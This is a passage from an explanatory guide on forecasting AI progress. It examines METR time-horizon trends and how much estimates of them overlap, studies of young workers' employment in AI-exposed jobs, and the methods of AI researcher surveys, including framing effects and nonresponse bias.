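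The most recent data may not always be the best choice, despite Cotra's experience. The 2024 trend rests on fewer models, and some of its speed may come from how the time-horizon scale measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR puts GPT-4o, from the spring of 2024, at about 5 minutes, and Lee gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 that December. Models therefore passed through this easier range during 2024, and a line fitted from that year may overstate later growth.

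Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for any single horizon, because a constant percentage error leaves the slope unchanged, as with utilisation in the compute series. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. By the same analysis, a systematic error the size of the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

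Reporting all three projections is better than choosing between them, unless there is a specific reason to believe that growth changed in a particular year. Like the compute series, METR's series has gaps. In the summer of 2026, it still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### Is a long horizon a good proxy for useful work?

METR (2026), a January note by one of the original paper's main authors, says that many people draw conclusions from time horizons that the evidence doesn't fully support. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long an AI works alone, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

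Even within software, the contractors start each task without knowing the project. Someone who knows it would be faster, so METR's two-hour estimate for a task is closer to the time a new hire would need. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and none requires working with a colleague. Some jobs are only worth automating at success rates above 98%, which METR can't measure without hundreds more tasks. According to the note, doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. Measuring how much time AI saves requires observing people using it, as METR has done in separate productivity trials.

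Some critics go further. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small sample of METR's peers. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of how hard a task is for a machine. A finding mentioned in the January note supports him. OpenAI found no correlation between the prices of a set of freelance jobs, which should roughly track an engineer's hours, and a model's success rate on them.

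Better evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these success rates into rough time horizons if we use 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups.

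| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are uncertain because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But they agree with Naam's estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses OpenAI's more detailed data. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he puts the October 80% horizon at 16 minutes and says it grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. For Google, he gives about nine minutes.

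So METR's chart seems to be a fair guide to how fast the 50% horizon is growing at OpenAI, but a poor guide to the horizon's level or to reliable performance. The gap between 2.2 hours and a working week is a factor of about 18. Part of it comes from the contractors' unfamiliarity with the tasks, which Naam says could account for up to a factor of ten. The rest presumably reflects the messiness of real work. Results from the new suite are consistent with this. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

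### Three organisations and a doubling time of four months

During 2026 three organisations gave a doubling time of about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives 4.2 months as the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). That figure doesn't describe the institute's own cyber tasks.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, gives a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Witkin quotes the group calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Anthropic says task length doubles "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the horizons it gives for its own models are METR's. All three groups therefore rely on METR's tasks and human times, and the institute's figure relies on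 them entirely. Their agreement mostly shows that they interpret the same data similarly.

The AI Futures Project's model also allows each doubling to be easier or harder than the one before. The size of this effect is the group's own judgement, and it matters more than whether the doubling time is 4 or 4.5 months. As a simplified example, suppose an AI model has a horizon of 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Seven doublings bring the horizon to 2,048 hours, about a year of work. This takes 28 months if every doubling takes four months, 21 months if each takes 10% less time than the last, and 38 months if each takes 10% more. According to METR's January note, the corresponding parameter in the group's model can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it.

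The group's original scenario has already diverged from the measurements. Naam reads its chart as predicting that models would complete months-long tasks by late 2026, but METR's update reportedly found a task length of about a week.

Some forecasts depend on METR less visibly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, and among the models METR has measured, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam describes how Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The test scores are new evidence, but the conversion into hours comes from METR, so any error in METR's human times carries over into the estimate.

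### How many sources is that really?

Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times the variance of a single estimate. With independent errors it would be 1/n. The number of independent sources that would give the same accuracy is therefore:

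effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Nobody can measure r precisely for a handful of forecasts, but a forecaster can make a reasonable guess. If each error is the sum of a part shared by all the sources and a part unique to that source, r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Suppose METR's choice of tasks accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in the three four-month figures. Then r is 0.9, and the three figures count as 1.07 sources. Adding an estimate with equally large but unrelated errors would raise this to about 2.07 if the forecaster weighted it properly. Adding a fourth group that used METR's data would raise it only to 1.08.

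Sources may also share assumptions without sharing data. The AI Futures Project's office is one floor above METR's, in a building that houses several AI safety groups. This proximity is a reason to seek a second opinion elsewhere, though it doesn't make either group wrong.

### Tracing a figure to its measurement

A forecaster can judge how much sources overlap by following each one's citations back to a page that describes the original measurement. This also catches errors that counting articles would seem to confirm. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed task length doubling about every four months. According to METR, the chart of March 2025 showed a doubling every seven months, and the faster rates came from later data and shorter windows.

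At the original measurement, note the version of the task suite, the success rate, the years in the fit and, for METR, whether the figure predates the correction of 3 March 2026. Then group the sources by where they end up:

| Figure | Whose measurement | What the source adds |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: 4.2 months | METR | A reading at 80% |
| AI Futures Project: 4 to 4.5 months | METR | A judgement about whether growth will speed up |
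| Anthropic: about 4 months | METR | Little or nothing |
| Todd: tasks of 30 to 40 hours | Anthropic for test scores, METR for human times | Newer models |
| OpenAI: 46% success on tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI | Different tasks and time estimates |

Only the last row doesn't rely on METR's data. OpenAI has an interest in making its agents look good, and it estimated the task lengths itself, but errors from either source have little to do with METR's errors. OpenAI's data is therefore a more useful check on the four-month figure than another forecast based on METR's chart.

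## Young workers' jobs: payroll records, household surveys and business surveys

The three estimates of a four-month doubling time agreed largely because they came from the same data. Researchers studying whether AI has reduced employment among young workers in the United States have several separate datasets and have reached different conclusions. Economists at Stanford find a large and growing gap in payroll records. Two economists at UCLA find no unusual rise in graduates' unemployment in a government survey, and two in Britain attribute much of the fall in junior hiring to remote work. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the datasets cover different people and measure different things.

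### A 19% gap in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ over 26 million US workers. It keeps only full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Holding the set of firms fixed prevents changes in ADP's customer base from looking like changes in employment, but it excludes firms that opened or closed in those years. Including them gives similar results. Compared with the whole economy, the sample has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants.

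Payroll records don't show how much AI could affect a job, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues give each occupation an exposure score. Their main score comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks listed for each occupation in a government database. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if this would require extra software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sort occupations into quintiles by exposure. Software development and customer service are among the highly exposed occupations.

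This score is a proxy for AI's effect on a job, since it reflects what a model could do, not whether the employer uses one. ADP anonymized the firms, so the researchers can't link them to records of AI adoption. They tried five other exposure measures, and under each one employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 10–13%.

The 19% figure compares June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over that period, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew about 10% in the other three:

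0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, even though young workers became less likely to leave those jobs.

Total employment of young workers in the sample fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% relative gap doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of their jobs. A relative gap also double-counts people who switch from exposed to less exposed occupations, because they shrink one group and enlarge the other. If each group starts with 100 workers and 5 make that switch, the gap is 9.5% (95 / 105 = 0.905) even though nobody has lost a job.

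The researchers have also changed how they calculate their headline figure. Earlier versions gave 13% and then 16%, from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Plotting 13%, 16% and 19% as one series would therefore mix two measures. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* announced the new figure on 12 August, but six days later KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) still quoted 16%.

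### The same comparison in government data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison using the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points in the ACS. The ACS figure's confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1. Both comparisons use the same ages, exposure scores and years, so the difference must come from the data. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees hardly changes its result.

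In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the ACS. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell 7.4 points relative to the least exposed in the payroll data but rose 24.5 points in the ACS. Part of the overall discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which led it to revise the weights that scale survey respondents up to the population. Without weights, the ACS gap is 4.7 points instead of 2.2. The payroll result is a reasonable guide to office industries, but a forecaster shouldn't apply it to the whole economy.

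Lee Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, provides another check using government administrative records, which don't depend on who buys payroll services from ADP. According to Klement's *Graduating in the age of AI*, Tucker found that employment of 22–24-year-olds fell in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, while employment of more experienced workers did not. But Tucker's comparison is by industry, so it can't separate a bank's programmers from its security guards.

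### Graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22–25 who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer enrolled. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so comparing a summer with the previous spring would show a jump every year.

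One analysis found no spike in young graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with previous summers. Their unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

Several differences between the studies could reconcile this with the payroll gap:

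- **Population.** Fairlie and Wu include graduates of every subject, many of whom do work with little exposure to AI. They exclude young people without degrees, who do appear in the payroll data.

- **Outcome.** A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed in the CPS. In payroll data, her absence lowers employment in an exposed occupation. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed but 42% were underemployed, meaning that they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. To detect an effect of AI, a forecaster would need to know how the second figure had changed.

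- **Period.** The payroll study measures change since November 2022, while Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years. Suppose AI had added 1 point to unemployment in 2023, 2 in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 4 in 2026. The average for 2022–2025 would already include 1.5 points, so the comparison would find only 2.5 of the 4. Going back further for a baseline brings in the pandemic.

- **Precision.** Suppose the survey reaches 2,000 such graduates each summer and 7% are unemployed (both numbers are illustrative). The difference between two summers then has a standard error of 0.8 points, so an increase of less than about 1.6 points would usually not be statistically significant.

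The result is different for the graduates most likely to be affected. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) assigns exposure by college major, based on the jobs that recent graduates of each major used to take, so even people without a job have an exposure score. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed new graduates, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If these graduates were a fifth of the total and nobody else was affected, employment among all graduates would fall by only one point, which would probably not show up in a sample like the one above.

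### Remote work as a rival explanation

Even a real gap might have a cause other than AI, such as remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that junior staff are harder to supervise and teach remotely, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people instead. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be most exposed to AI. Across occupations, rankings by remote work potential and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77.

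Their data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They use 243 million new hires from online résumés to measure the share of hires who are junior, and 407 million job adverts to measure the share asking for at most three years' experience. They first estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately. An increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both in one regression, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

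The correlation alone could produce this pattern. If remote work caused a 5-point fall and AI had no effect, a regression that included only AI would still show a fall of about 0.77 × 5 = 3.9 points, if we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one. The correlation also makes the two effects harder to separate. Other things equal, it multiplies the standard errors in the joint regression by 1 / √(1 − 0.77²), or about 1.6.

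Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded in their August update by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll regression, which reduced the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles from 18 points to 15. They also replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They conclude that the two studies' results differ because of the data. But the replication measured a slightly different outcome, because it defined junior hires by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a data company's rating of each role's seniority.

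Occupations exposed to AI or to remote work, but not both, are especially useful for telling the two effects apart. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, do work that is exposed to AI but can't be done from home. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations even among jobs that can't be done from home, so remote work can't easily explain the difference.

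Peter Cappelli, a management professor, objected in Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler offer "only very indirect measures of remote work". Lambert and Schindler did run one test based on which firms and regions had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022, and it gave similar results. Their findings don't rule out large effects of AI, because they concern the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and wouldn't show an equal fall in both or an effect that began in 2026.

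Timing is another problem for the AI explanation. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of that fall had happened by November 2022 and only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. According to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, they conceded in a February follow-up that AI's effects may have begun as late as 2024.

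The effects of education are harder to separate from those of AI. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the payroll gap, from 18 points to 9. If something else has hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, the control removes part of that effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as a range, and don't claim that either measures what AI has caused.

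### A changed question in the business survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they use AI. Employ America uses the survey to argue that AI came too late to explain graduates' trouble in the job market. Only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, when graduates had already been losing ground to other workers for years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey counts a three-person shop as much as a bank and people may use AI at work without their employer reporting it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers use AI.

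*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed its question about firms' use of AI in November 2025. The old wording asked about AI used in producing goods or services, so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could reasonably have answered no. About 10% of firms reported using AI under the old wording in late 2025, and about 18% did under the new, broader wording that November. The share of firms using AI is very unlikely to have nearly doubled in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the change in wording.

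Joining the two series would make this difference look like growth. Under the old wording, the share rose from 3.7% to about 10% in 26 months, a doubling time of about 18 months. If a forecaster used 18% as the last point instead, the doubling time would appear to be 11 months.

| Method | Projected share in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start at 18%, use the growth rate from the old wording | 28% |
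| Start at 18%, use the growth rate from the joined series | 37% |

The first method is safer, though it assumes that both kinds of use grow equally fast. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 to match the new ones would apply the same assumption to the past, and that assumption could easily be wrong if firms adopted AI for office work later than for their products. The best way to measure the effect of a new wording is to give the old and new questions to random halves of the same sample, as some surveys of AI researchers have done. Without such a test, a forecaster should fit a trend only to answers to the same question.

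### Choosing a source for an employment forecast

| Source | Latest data used above | Access | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll | June 2026 | Private, with monthly summaries | Changes in exposed occupations at larger firms |
| CPS | August 2026 | Public | Unemployment in broad groups |
| ACS | 2024 | Public | Checking payroll results against the whole economy |
| Résumés and job adverts | 2025 | Mostly commercial | The experience firms look for when hiring |
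| Census business survey | November 2025 | Public | Adoption by firms, within one wording |

Private data can be less timely than public data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published June's payroll data in August, while Fairlie and Wu published August's household data in September. The advantage of the payroll data is their size, which lets researchers study one age group in one set of occupations. The CPS has too few people in such narrow groups for reliable monthly figures. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) pools twelve months of the survey to describe young graduates' occupations, which makes the figures steadier but slower to show a recent change.

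Outsiders can't fully check results that rely on private data. Anyone can download occupation-level figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, but not the records behind them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they matched job titles to occupations, their within-firm estimates changed more than the simple comparison did, which only someone with the records could have discovered. ADP also funds the Stanford lab and can review the paper to protect confidential information.

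Employers' hiring plans are even more timely, because they concern jobs that don't exist yet, but they can change quickly. *The Capability Transfer* cites a survey in which employers planned in the autumn to hire 2.4% fewer 2026 graduates, but by spring planned to hire 5.6% more.

A forecast should specify which dataset will settle the question, because that choice can matter more than the trend. For example, the gap for young workers in exposed occupations grew by 4 points in the payroll data in the 11 months to June 2026, and at the same pace it would reach about 23% by mid-2027. But from 2022 to 2024, the gap in the ACS was only a sixth of the payroll gap, or about a third without weights. If those ratios still hold, the ACS gap in mid-2027 would be 4% to 8%.

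## Surveys of AI researchers about when machines will match people

Forecasters often ask AI researchers to estimate when machines will be able to do everything people do, because payroll records and household surveys only show what has already happened. The best-known surveys of researchers are by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the combined forecast moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the last. But when AI Impacts asked about almost the same event in different words in the 2024 survey, the combined forecast was 2098.

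### Who gets an invitation

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of the working addresses.

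This frame spares the organisers from judging who counts as an expert, but it probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The respondents are also not all veterans. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

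AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the organisers try to get replies from people who aren't especially interested in the subject. They write to each researcher individually and offer $50 for about 15 minutes of their time. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risks. They also send an advance notice and many reminders. In 2022 the reminders raised the response rate from 8–9% to about 17%.

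AI Impacts ran the newest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). They then removed the 23% of respondents they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If the same share of the invitations went to the wrong people, the response rate among the intended population was still about 10%.

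| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The answers in the last row were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so a forecaster who cites them as researchers' views in 2026 is misdating them. Opinion can change a lot in less than 21 months, as it did between 2022 and 2023.

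### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which rises from 0 towards 100%. They then average the curves year by year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

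The combined date is the year by which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the median respondent's date. Suppose three respondents put the chance by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the combined date falls before 2047, although two of the three think the event probably won't happen by then. Very confident respondents can therefore move the combined date more than they would move a median.

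The forecast date for machines matching people at all tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the additional venues notably affected opinion. But forecasts for 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for a task expected within ten years has less room to move than the date for a distant milestone, but researchers still seem to have changed their minds much more about the distant future than about the next few years.

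### A year for a given probability, or a probability for a given year

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. AI Impacts tests for these effects by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question, so that differences between the people in each group can't explain differences in the answers.

Forecasts differ with the format of the question. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half give the probability that it will be reached by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the 50% point for all tasks was 2040 among those who named years and 2057 among those who gave probabilities. Earlier editions had shown the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give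 the two equal weight, which produces the 2047 forecast.

The two question formats gave dates 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If one organisation had used fixed years in 2022 and another had used fixed probabilities in 2023, comparing their results would have greatly exaggerated the change. The shift still looks real, because even the later of the two 2023 answers was closer than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

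### Every task or every occupation

The other test varies what machines must be able to do. In one version, researchers estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. In the other, they estimate when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labor. In both versions, respondents are asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

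In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. The later dates for occupations are strange, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it.

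Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the version about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who get the version about occupations first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to go, which may bring obstacles to mind. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may estimate dates for adoption despite the instructions.

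The versions differ in many ways, so random assignment shows that something about the questions affects the answers, but not which part. AI Impacts could find out by changing one thing at a time, for example by asking some respondents about all occupations without first asking about truck drivers and surgeons. Each version would need enough respondents; in 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

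Exact wording is easy to lose when others repeat a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the gap correctly but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition from an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Anyone who relied on the review would think the gap needed no explanation, since matching a typical person in most professions is obviously easier than beating people in all of them.

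A forecaster who needs a single forecast can pool the answers to the two questions. Adamczewski does this in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and finds a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends giving two points like these instead of a single year. This wide range shows the disagreement that a single date such as 2047 hides.

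Format can matter even more for small probabilities. AI Impacts mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the probability of human extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result. She adds that someone who really means 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%, the median answer in 2023. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't show which format better reflects what people believe.

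The type of question also affects the results. In the 2024 survey, half of the researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Portfolio contrasts this with another survey, of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, because someone can consider a disaster 10% likely and still worry more from day to day about misinformation.

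### What the people who didn't reply could change

Low response rates leave room for large errors. If r is the response rate, the share of the whole population that agrees with a claim is:

share in population = r × share among respondents + (1 − r) × share among non-respondents

A survey of machine learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues reached 2,652 authors and received 524 responses, a rate of 20%. If half of the respondents agree with some claim, they make up 10% of the population. The true share could then be anywhere from 10%, if none of the non-respondents agree, to 90%, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues used only 296 of the responses, and counting just those would widen the range to between 6% and 94%.

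For the 1,489 people who answered the 2024 question about extinction, the usual margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, but that covers only random sampling error. With a response rate of 10%, the worst case for nonresponse is 45 points either way. A larger survey with the same response rate has the same worst-case range.

The worst case is also very unlikely, because it requires everyone who ignored the email to hold the same opinion. It is more useful to estimate how much more likely people on one side are to reply. If those who agree with a claim are three times as likely to reply as those who don't, and half of the respondents agree, the true share is 25%. If they are a third as likely, it is 75%. With a factor of 1.5 instead of three, the true share ranges from 40% to 60%.

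| Assumption | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| None, 10% reply | 5% to 95% |
| None, 20% reply | 10% to 90% |
| One side up to 3 times as likely to reply | 25% to 75% |
| One side up to 1.5 times as likely to reply | 40% to 60% |

AI Impacts has some evidence on which assumption is reasonable, because in 2023 it looked up demographic details of many researchers who hadn't replied to its survey. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

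These differences have little effect on the forecast date. Respondents who studied in Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than the others. If half of the invited researchers studied there (an illustrative figure), they would make up 42% of respondents instead of 50%. Correcting for this would move an average date earlier by about 0.9 years (0.08 × 11).

Demographic checks can't rule out that people's opinions affected whether they replied. Grace's evidence on this is more anecdotal. An informal poll suggested that opinion might explain around 10% of refusals, though she doubts the figure is that high. Even at 10%, if all of those people disagreed with a claim that half of the respondents accept, the true share accepting it would be 46% at a 15% response rate. This assumes that the other non-respondents think like the respondents.

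The best check is on the answers about extinction, which critics most often attribute to worried people being keener to reply. AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Their median answer was 5%, the same as for the whole group in 2023. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when the questions turned to extinction.

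No equally good check exists for the dates. A researcher who finds the field exciting may expect fast progress and enjoy answering questions about it, without having thought much about the social consequences. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. A cheaper test is to compare the dates given by people who replied at once with those given by people who needed several reminders. If the late repliers give later dates, people who never replied might give even later ones.

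The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so some of the five-year shift in the forecast date for all tasks could come from a change in who replied.

### Other lists of experts

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. One of the conferences was about artificial general intelligence, and people who think it impossible are unlikely to attend. The most cited authors are a better-defined group, but citations take years to build up, so they reflect past work. The results are more informative for each group separately, because the combined average weights each group by how many of its members replied and doesn't describe any particular population.

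AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from lists of published authors. But a survey of authors can still be hard to interpret. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the first figure by 8 points either way.

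The definition probably explains much of the difference from AI Impacts' dates. Cybernews defined artificial general intelligence as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. AI Impacts asked about machines that beat people at every task, including physical ones, and do so more cheaply, so a researcher could consistently answer "already here" to the first question and "2060" to the second.

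A convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach, is even weaker evidence of what a profession thinks. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of three large AI companies. Palisade found them through its own contacts and says that safety staff are over-represented. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while the median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was 10% for a broader set of outcomes. The interviews can show why particular people are worried, but forecasters should not average their numbers.

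### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, chose a different design for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It picks its experts and puts new rounds of questions to them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the institute looks for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy experts. The panel therefore includes company staff whom a list of conference authors increasingly misses. But the results depend on the institute's judgement of who is prominent, and they can't be statistically generalised to all AI researchers.

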